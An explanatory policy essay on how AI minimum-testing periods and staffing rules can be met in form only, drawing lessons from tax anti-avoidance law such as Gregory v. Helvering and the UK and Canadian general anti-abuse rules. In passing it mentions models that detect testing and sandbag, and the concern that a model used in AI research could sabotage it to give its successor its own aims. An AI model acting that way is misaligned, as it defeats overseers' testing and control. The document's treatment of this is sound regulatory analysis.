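# Loopholes in minimum testing periods and staffing rules for AI, and how tax and accounting regulators have closed similar ones

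## What testing mandates require and how they can be met in form only

A testing mandate requires the developer of an AI model to check it for dangers before using or selling it. Legislators are mostly concerned with the largest general-purpose models, called frontier models. They worry that these models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people running them. Some mandates, and a larger number of proposals, require a set number of days of testing, a set number of days of holding the model back, or a certain amount of staff, money or computing power.

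Numerical testing requirements are easy to check, but they are also easy to meet without doing the work the legislator wanted. A developer could meet a sixty-day minimum by leaving a model untouched on a server for sixty days. Tax and accounting authorities know this problem well. When a tax depends on how many days a person spends in a country, people count their days, and when tax relief depends on a certain type of spending, companies classify more of their spending as that type. These authorities' responses are the closest precedent AI regulators have, because no American or European authority has yet enforced a numerical minimum for testing a frontier model.

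### From training run to release

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Developers produce the weights in a main training run, often called pretraining, in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers for weeks or months until the model predicts text well. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that developers don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint is also a working model, only slightly weaker than the final one.

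Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Post-training can add abilities as well as change behaviour, so testing a checkpoint from before post-training may miss what the finished model can do. Developers also tend to make several versions from one checkpoint, sometimes including one not trained to refuse harmful requests.

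The company then usually uses the model internally to write code and do research on later models. This internal deployment can begin well before anyone outside the company has seen the model. Release may also come in steps. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos system to roughly 50 approved partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google (R&D World, 2026).

Developers test a model at several points in this sequence. They run quick automated benchmarks on checkpoints throughout training. Specialists also try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards, which takes longer and requires a version close to the final one. This work starts again when the developer changes the model after release. There is no technical point at which a model is finished, so a testing mandate has to define one. It also has to specify which uses must wait until testing is done. A rule that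 delays only public release does not restrict internal deployment.

According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026. A two-month testing period would have fitted easily between releases in 2023, but now the next model may arrive before the period for the last one ends.

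### Mandates, avoidance and evasion

A time-based mandate requires a developer to test a model, or hold it back, for a minimum period before a given use. A resource-based mandate sets a minimum amount of staff, hours, money or computing power for testing or safety work. Both apply only to covered models, meaning those that meet the rule's definition.

Requiring a developer to test a model for sixty days is different from requiring it to delay release for sixty days. A testing period is meant to give people time to find dangers, so days without testing defeat its purpose. A waiting period may be meant only to slow the developer down, in which case days without testing still serve its purpose. A law that does not say which purpose it has will be hard to enforce against a developer who lets the sixty days pass without testing.

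Avoidance means following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, whereas evasion means breaking the rule and hiding it. Suppose a law requires 60 days of testing before a company uses a new model in its own research, but sets no other conditions. The company ends its main training run on 1 March, names the last checkpoint as the model, and gives three testers slow access to it. Its engineers continue post-training until 25 April. The testers have the finished version for five days before the research teams start using it on 30 April. This is avoidance, because everything the company has told the regulator is true, yet the version in use was tested for only five days. If the research teams had started using the model on 10 April and altered the access logs to hide it, that would have been evasion.

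Companies can meet resource requirements in form only, mostly by relabelling, which means giving an activity, person, cost or model a new name so that it falls inside or outside a rule. If a law requires fifty safety staff, a company with twenty can change the job titles of thirty other employees.

An authority that faces evasion needs inspectors and penalties, because the rule already forbids the conduct. Inspectors alone achieve little against avoidance, because they will find that the company has complied with the rule as written. The authority needs either a better definition (of "model", "test" or "safety staff") or the power to look past formal compliance.

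### The rules and proposals as of December 2026

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the closest thing to a numerical testing period now in operation. Independent experts prepared the code, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and under the code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

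The Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models, sets out the conditions for evaluations in Appendix 3. Signatories promise their evaluation teams "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests, as appropriate to the risk and to the novelty of the method. The next sentence of the final text gives an illustration: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Because the duty is to give appropriate time, a signatory that spent twelve days on a familiar test could argue that it had complied, and one that spent twenty on a wholly new method might still not have done so.

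The appendix gives no figures for resources. It calls for "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as "adequate staffing" and engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. A signatory that engages independent external evaluators may rely on their assurance that they have enough people. The appendix does give indicative qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field.

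The same appendix contains a second period of 20 business days, with a quite different effect. Signatories must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or unless they search early and cannot appoint anyone qualified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer has a reason to want the search to fail, because it may then go ahead without outside testing, although it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

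The main text in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for "a period of up to 30 days" before its planned release to other trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could stay within the limit by giving access for one afternoon. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Under a separate clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

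The 30-day figure looks like the product of bargaining. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. It is hard to say how the framework works in practice because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, it was still unknown which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The article's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, so a developer may feel less free to refuse than the order implies.

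The longest period under discussion comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's), a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During this period, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Mandatory testing is a separate element, so the 60 to 90 days do not indicate how long testing should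 take.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for itself. After training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the commitment and judges it badly inadequate. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

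The wording restricts Anthropic's own research on capabilities but does not mention safety research, ordinary product work or sales to customers. It also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. These gaps are unremarkable in a voluntary experiment, but if a statute used the same wording, a developer's lawyers would look there first for loopholes.

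Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of engineers and researchers who had been making its models more capable. They now work on safeguards, security and alignment, and more than 100 others were following. The transfers were voluntary on Anthropic's part, but a resource-based mandate would require similar steps. An outsider could confirm the transfers from personnel records without learning what work the transferred staff actually do.

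Other proposals require testing but do not centre on a minimum number of days. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a draft law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026). According to its summary, which gives no minimum period, the law would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. A 2025 bill would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. The penalty for staying out of the programme, or for breaching the bill's ban on deployment, would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with two provisions that depend on judgement, a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe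 models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The statutes in force set no minimum either. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. A developer must say what assessment it carried out, but the law does not specify how long the assessment must last or how many people must work on it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but it also sets no minimum duration or staffing level. No US federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

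| Rule or proposal | Number | Starting event | What it blocks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | 20 business days, as an example of appropriate time; "adequate" staff and compute | None named | Placing a model on the EU market before the developer has assessed its risks and found them acceptable | Voluntary; signatories use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
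| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days (a maximum) | The developer gives the government access | Release to other trusted partners, if the developer takes part | Voluntary framework, unpublished |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it | End of training of a significantly more capable frontier model | Use of the model to improve future frontier models | Proposal to Congress |
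| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | End of training of a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's use of the model in capability research | Voluntary experiment |
| Future of Life Institute's draft act | None in the published summary | Planned use or deployment | Use or deployment before independent testing; the most dangerous systems entirely | Draft by an advocacy group |
| California's SB 53 | None for testing | Deployment of a new frontier model | Nothing; it requires disclosure | Binding state law |

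Only the EU code's 20 business days are presented as the time testing takes. They come to about 28 calendar days, more than half of the median 49-day gap between releases. Amodei's 60 to 90 days are longer than that gap, so a developer who released at the median pace and had to wait that long for every model would always have at least one model waiting.

The total delay from a waiting period depends on its length and on how many times a developer has to wait, so it matters which models count as new. Häggström supposes six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, but a developer who could present three of those generations as updates to an existing model would wait only 42.

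Forecasts of what a waiting period would achieve also assume full compliance, so avoidance would shorten the delays they predict. Lifland, who works on such forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland says this "generously" assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They say the effect is this small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures all come from one speculative model and are very uncertain.

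### Why regulators count inputs

Legislators want models to be safe, but nobody can measure safety directly. Serious harms may be rare, or may appear only when a particular user combines the model with particular tools, so clean test results do not prove that a model is safe. Weak testing also produces clean results, since a model looks safer than it is when testers lack the skill or computing power to bring out what it can do. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the EU code calls for evaluators to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

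The methods are also immature. OpenAI published a proposal for federal oversight in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that most of what would make the scheme function "has yet to be built", including the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing. Lifland supports a government power to block dangerous models but expects contested judgement calls whenever an agency uses it, given the state of the science of risk assessment. An agency that blocks a release on a contested judgement must defend its decision against a company with more staff, more data and a large financial interest in the outcome.

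Testing time, staffing and computing power are easier to check. A calendar shows when a period began, payroll records show who worked on testing, and data-centre logs show how much computing power the testers used. An official can check all of these without settling any scientific dispute, and a developer can plan for them. Lawmakers in many fields regulate inputs when the result is hard to observe. A minimum testing period has some value, because nobody can run a demanding evaluation in an afternoon and the minimum stops a developer from trying. But it cannot ensure that the developer uses the required days well. A twenty-day minimum can be expected to produce a competent evaluation when developers want to test well and lack only the time. That becomes less likely when a developer wants to get through the twenty days at the lowest cost, which is an understandable aim when a new model is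 due every seven weeks.

There are three main views on how to prevent developers from meeting testing mandates in form only. One is to keep fixed minimums and define their terms tightly enough to prevent evasion. Another is to add a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets an authority disregard arrangements made mainly to defeat the law's purpose. The third is to replace minimum testing days and staff numbers with a requirement that the developer show the model is safe enough for its intended use, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence).

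## The case for fixed minimum periods and staffing levels

The case for exact thresholds, meaning rules that depend on a number or a yes-or-no fact, starts from the fact that days and staff numbers are easier to check than safety itself. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that researchers do not know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have little basis for judging such cases and would be under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover prefers a crude restriction now, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

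A fixed number also applies equally to every competitor. Constantin reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that tests longer than its rivals therefore loses ground, but if the law requires every company to test for sixty days, those days don't put it at a disadvantage.

Fixed minimums also leave officials less room for favouritism. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this point about limits on computing power, and it also applies to minimum testing periods. A government cannot easily use a uniform limit to punish a company it dislikes. A company could still bribe an official to overlook a breach, but investigators could compare the records with the limit. If the official were assessing risk instead, nobody could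 prove that the assessment was biased.

Most of these authors regard fixed numbers as second best. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal system would cap the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors, but expects such a system to need more preparation and to be easy to run badly. The government could impose a simpler limit with almost no preparation.

The same reasoning supports minimum resources. The group would have companies devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. A staffing minimum would be just as easy to count, and would make up for a weakness in a minimum set only in days. Three testers can do at most 180 days of work in sixty days and twenty can do 1,200, yet both teams satisfy a sixty-day minimum.

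### Wang's filing system for checkpoints

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes an unusually concrete design for a fixed period. The design relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash, so an auditor who has the hash can later confirm which version the developer filed without ever holding the model.

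The system would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets the waiting period at X calendar days. X would be 10 at first and might rise to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends the auditor a hash of each one it may want to use.
3. For X days after the filing, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also continue training the checkpoint's weights, which does not count as use.
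4. After X days, the developer may put the checkpoint to general use inside the company.

Recall the company that named its 1 March checkpoint as the model, kept training until 25 April and put the result to work on 30 April. Under Wang's system the April version would have its own hash and its own wait. If the company filed the hash on 25 April and X were 60, its research teams could not use that version until 24 June. (How much a developer may alter a version before it needs a new wait is a harder question.)

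Capability determines which models the rule covers. A model family becomes covered as soon as any of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose a regulator took "substantially" to mean five points on some index, and a developer released a series of updates that each gained two points. If the regulator compared each update with the one before, none would be covered. Because the rule compares them with the last model that waited, the third update is six points ahead and has to wait. Models below a minimum capability level are exempt because they are too weak to matter.

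Coverage is also the least exact part of the design, because someone has to decide what "substantially" means and measure it. The developer first declares whether a model is covered. If it declares that the model is not covered and later finds that it is, the developer pays a penalty, which Wang does not specify.

Emergencies are an exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor may release that named checkpoint early, for that incident only. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days.

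### The three choices in the design

Wang presents the proposal as one setting of three choices: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks and when it starts.

The wait could last a set number of days or until the developer meets some condition. Wang's concrete version uses calendar days, which avoids arguments over whether the developer has met a condition. She suggests X may need to rise because more capable models have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time or a model has a memory of earlier work.

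The wait could block public release, internal use or the training of later checkpoints. Wang would block internal use but let training continue. If each filing stopped training, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and testers would see less of how the model was changing. A halt would also create what Wang calls an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers keep finding better training methods during the halt and the next run applies them all at once, producing a larger jump in ability. The drawback of letting training continue is that the next checkpoint keeps improving while testers examine the last one.

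The period could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the version the developer uses. Starting from the first would let most of the period pass before the model was finished, and the other two options would require someone to decide which checkpoint is final or similar enough. Wang avoids both problems by giving each checkpoint its own period, starting on its filing date.

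A filed hash shows that a set of weights existed on a certain date, not that anyone tested them, so a developer could still satisfy Wang's central rule by waiting without testing. The rule does make testing less of a sacrifice, because the developer cannot use the checkpoint for other work during those days anyway. Testing then takes only the testers' time and some computing power.

### Waits that slow AI research

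Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between model generations has a different main purpose, which is to slow a loop in which each model helps to build a better one, which then does the same job faster. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, he calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The proposal came weeks after Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin. Amodei does not propose a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

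The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer lag, under which only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. At the median gap of 49 days between releases, a developer's researchers would be using a model about five releases behind its newest. The group's main concern is that a model involved in research could sabotage it by trying to give its successor its own aims. The lag would delay the point at which a model capable of that had the opportunity. The public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers did, giving society more time to respond.

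The group also argues to sceptics that people who disagree about the pace of AI could accept the same rule. If AI-assisted research speeds up only slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule does little harm. If it speeds up quickly, the lag has a large effect, but that is when the group thinks a delay is most needed.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, endorses Amodei's wait but adds that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, sets no minimum period and would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. Anyone can check a release date without access to the company. But these rules also give companies a reason to release models sooner, so a law that combined them with mandatory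 testing would have to require the testing before release.

| Proposal | Length | Start of the period | What must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Use in improving future frontier models |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | Any part in AI research and development |
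| Patel | At least 90 days | Public release | Use in building the model's successor |

Wang's proposal is probably the simplest of these to enforce inside a company, because almost any use of a waiting checkpoint is a breach. A rule with an exact number in it can still depend on judgement. Under Amodei's wait or the nine-month lag, an auditor has to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this.

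Supporters also disagree about whether days are the best thing to count. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research as equal to or slightly better than a deployment lag. They would ideally use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect later. They think the two are close enough in value that political feasibility should decide between them.

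### When a rule costs less than a standard

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of this choice. It distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, for example 60 days of testing, while a court or agency decides afterwards what a standard such as "adequate time" requires. A rule usually takes more work to create than a standard but less to use, because lawmakers work out the right number in advance. Under a standard, each company must work out what the law requires of it, and an official must then do the same.

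The comparison therefore depends on how often the law applies. Let R and S be the costs of creating the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each of them once, and n the number of decisions. The rule is cheaper overall when

R + n × r < S + n × s

which, if s is larger than r, means when n is greater than (R − S) ÷ (s − r). Take some invented figures. Creating the rule costs 40 units and creating the standard costs 10, while each decision costs 1 unit under the rule and 4 under the standard. The rule is then cheaper after ten decisions. Five developers who each released a model every 49 days would need about 35 decisions a year, at a total cost of 75 units under the rule and 150 under the standard.

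The cost of each decision is a stronger argument for rules here than the number of cases, since thirty-five is small next to the millions of tax returns an ordinary tax rule governs. If Westover is right about the state of risk assessment, every judgement about "adequate" testing would be expensive and open to dispute. The developer would also know far more than the agency about what a proper test costs, and could use that knowledge in the dispute.

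Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer can put a sixty-day period into its release schedule a year ahead, but if the rule requires "adequate time", it has to guess what an official will decide later. A fixed period helps the public only if it has the right conditions attached, because developers can learn about a gap in the rule just as easily.

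### Closing loopholes one at a time

Supporters expect companies to look for gaps and would write a clause to close each one. Tax lawyers call such clauses specific anti-avoidance rules. The AI Futures Project, for example, would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers, which would leave less for building better ones. A company could get around this by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data, or by training new models on records of its customers' use. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, with auditors inside the company checking both.

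Sometimes closing a loophole means removing an exception. Ideally the nine-month lag would not apply to testing, safety research or monitoring, but a company could relabel capability research as safety research. If the exceptions turned out to be too complicated or too easy to game, the group would drop them. Safety researchers, including those at honest companies, would then lose the newest models as tools.

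The usual objection to patching loopholes is that the patches come late. A regulator has to notice a tactic, understand it, draft a clause and wait for it to take effect. If that takes a year, a developer at the median pace will have released about seven models. Tax authorities are slow too, but they can often recover unpaid tax later, whereas an AI regulator cannot take back research that a company has already done with a model it should have been holding.

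Each patch also adds new terms to argue over. For example, if a rule banned buying AI-generated data, people could dispute whether the ban covers data that a person has lightly edited. A heavily patched rule is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, because lawmakers settle its content in advance, but it costs more to write and follow. On the invented figures above, the 75 units saved in a year would cover one complete rewrite of the rule but not two.

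Supporters can reduce the delay by finding loopholes before a law takes full effect. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to pilot all of its proposals. It would start the minimum share of computing power reserved for safety at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability research. A pilot should expose careless definitions, but it is less likely to expose elaborate schemes, because a company has much less reason to build one around 5% of its computing power than around 25%.

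A legislature could also keep ordinary liability law in force alongside the fixed minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. A developer that let its sixty days run out without testing could still lose in court if its model hurt someone. But "reasonable care" is a broad standard, and a court would normally apply it only after harm had occurred.

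## The case for a rule against avoidance in general terms

A general anti-avoidance rule is also a broad standard, but a regulator can use it before any harm occurs. The legislature keeps the sixty-day requirement and adds the rule as a further clause. The main argument for adding it is that no list of specific fixes will close every loophole.

In the 1990s two British scholars, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, described what they called "creative compliance", in which a company uses a rule's wording to escape its control without breaking it. Adding detail to the rule may not help, because a well-advised company can arrange its affairs to fall just outside each new definition.

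David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why this makes rules grow. A precise rule gives odd results for unusual transactions. Drafters could ignore those transactions with little harm if they stayed rare, but taxpayers look for them, and they soon become common. The drafters then have to write provisions for cases that would otherwise hardly ever arise. If a general standard covers those cases instead, the drafters can keep the rule short.

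### The company that existed for six days

American courts trace their version of this standard to the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend, which would have been much higher than tax on a capital gain.

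The Revenue Act of 1928 seemed to offer a way to pay less tax. A shareholder who received stock "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization" owed no tax on receiving it. The Act defined a reorganization to include any transfer of a company's assets to a second company, as long as the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

Gregory set up a second company, Averill Corporation, on 18 September 1928. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. Averill did no other business, and on 24 September it dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

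The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as though United Mortgage had paid her the whole sale price as a dividend. The Supreme Court agreed with the commissioner, although it accepted that she had followed the terms of the definition and said that a taxpayer's right to reduce tax by lawful means "cannot be doubted". The Court asked whether the transaction, apart from the tax motive, "was the thing which the statute intended". It read "reorganization" to mean the rearrangement of a company's business, but Averill had no business and served only to transfer shares from United Mortgage to Gregory.

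The developer that named its 1 March checkpoint as the model and then kept training until 25 April is in much the same position. It had a model and testers, and it let sixty days pass. A court that followed *Gregory* would ask whether this was testing in the sense the legislature meant. The court could answer more easily if the statute required the developer to "test" the model for sixty days than if it only required sixty days to pass, because "test", like "reorganization", has an ordinary meaning that the court can compare with what the developer did.

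### The American two-part test

Later courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, under which they disregard a transaction that follows the tax code but has no real effect apart from saving tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the code in 2010. The reason, according to a House report from that year quoted in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), is that a system made only of rules "cannot efficiently prescribe the appropriate outcome of every conceivable transaction".

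Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, set out the test. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts:

1. The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from its federal income tax effects.
2. The taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

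The government therefore wins if the transaction fails either part. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction with the return, and good faith is generally no defence. Someone who avoided $10 million in tax would owe that amount plus a penalty of $2 million, or $4 million without adequate disclosure.

*Liberty Global* is a useful case because the government had also tried to fix the specific loophole. In June 2018 Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, began planning to exploit a mismatch in the previous year's tax reform. Certain taxes on a foreign subsidiary's profits applied only if it had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. Over four days that December, the company and its affiliates created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary and then sold their stake to Liberty Global's British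 parent. The paper earnings let the company treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and claim a deduction for all of it.

The Treasury had noticed the gap and issued a regulation to close it, retroactive to the start of 2018. A district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had issued it without the required public consultation. The same court could still apply the general doctrine, and used it to refuse the company a refund of nearly $110 million. The company had conceded that the first three of its four steps failed both parts of the test. Its only argument was that the doctrine was not "relevant" to those steps. In April 2026 two of the three appeal judges rejected that argument, and in August the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting.

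The dispute over the word "relevant" affects how widely the doctrine applies. The majority considered the doctrine relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. Judge Eid, dissenting, objected that this gives the government "a blank check". She would apply the doctrine only where the tax provision itself depends on economic reality, as a deduction for a "loss" does. She would not apply it where Congress has left taxpayers a free choice, such as whether to finance a business with debt or shares.

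The US Tax Court had already held unanimously, in *Patel v. Commissioner* (Judge Jones, 2025), that the relevance of the economic substance doctrine is a separate question from its two-part test. The case concerned Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, and his wife. Over four tax years, his businesses paid just over $4.5 million in premiums to small insurance companies he had set up, while still buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. An assistant had emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay" into one of the companies. The court found the doctrine relevant and upheld penalties, but the tax authority, the IRS, lost its economic substance penalty for 2013 because its agent had not obtained the supervisor's approval that the law required.

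The government has used the statute sparingly. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025), *Patel* was the Tax Court's first opportunity to examine when the 2010 statute applies. This is partly because the IRS required executive approval before staff could impose the penalty or, from 2011, raise the doctrine at all (Hodes and Silva, *Codified Economic Substance*, 2026). In 2022 the IRS replaced this requirement with a duty to consult its lawyers, and use of the doctrine appears to have risen since. In *Harty v. Commissioner*, the IRS has asked the Tax Court to apply the doctrine to a series of instalment sales. The government's wins show that the doctrine can defeat a scheme that follows the letter of the code, but not how many schemes it has deterred.

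### Britain's panel and Canada's reform

Britain's general anti-abuse rule covers arrangements that taxpayers entered into on or after 17 July 2013. The rule is meant for the worst cases, so it has a deliberately high threshold, which tax advisers call the double reasonableness test. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded" as a reasonable course of action, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*. A tribunal that thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still allow it if a sensible person could think it reasonable.

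Under the advisory panel's terms of reference in HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* (2018), the tax authority, HMRC, may not cancel a tax advantage under the rule until the panel has considered the case, except through provisional notices. The panel's opinion is not binding, but a tribunal must take it into account. Since 2016, one opinion can also cover other taxpayers with equivalent arrangements, according to Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*.

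The panel did not publish its first opinion until August 2017, four years after the rule took effect. The case concerned taxpayers who had used gold bullion to reward key employees, and the panel found the arrangements "abnormal and contrived", according to *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime* (Goodall, 2017). By about May 2019, the panel had issued twelve opinions for HMRC and none for taxpayers, according to Ross Martin's *GAAR opinions disguised remuneration using bonds and gilts*. In July 2019 it reached a similar conclusion about a scheme that disguised pay through dual payments (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026). Another opinion, on repaying a shareholder's loan through group companies, instead addressed when such arrangements may not be abusive, as Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* reported.

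Twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because HMRC chooses which cases to send and several of the twelve concerned the same kind of scheme. It still suggests that experts can apply a test of reasonableness consistently when the arrangements are blatant. Goodall thought in 2017 that it was too early to judge the rule as a deterrent, and noted that HMRC had published 18 new warnings about avoidance schemes since the rule began.

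Canada has had a general rule against tax avoidance since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. The rule used to cover transactions carried out primarily for a tax benefit. It now covers those where the benefit was "one of the main purposes", according to Parr Business Law's *Bill-C59 New GAAR Rules*. A lack of economic substance also counts against a transaction, though it is not decisive. The accounting firm EY lists other changes, including a preamble, a 25% penalty with some exceptions, and a longer period in which the government can reassess a return. Parliament also wrote into legislation much of what had rested on tests from the Supreme Court of Canada. In *Significant changes to GAAR* (2024), Doane Grant Thornton expects the government to win more easily. The new penalty applies only to transactions from 20 June 2024 onwards, so there is little evidence yet on whether that forecast is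 right.

### A model clause for an AI testing law

A clause for a sixty-day testing law could combine parts of these rules:

1. The purpose of the testing period is to let competent testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version of a model that the developer will use, before the developer uses it.
2. The regulator may disregard an arrangement if it shows that the arrangement gives testers substantially less opportunity to do this than the period would ordinarily give them, and that one of its main purposes was to reduce the testing.
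3. An arrangement includes any series of steps that the developer planned together. It does not include a choice that this Act or the regulator's guidance expressly permits.
4. If the regulator disregards an arrangement, only days that served the purpose in paragraph 1 count towards the period.
5. The regulator must obtain the opinion of an independent panel before it makes a final order. It may suspend use of the model for up to 30 days while the panel considers the case.

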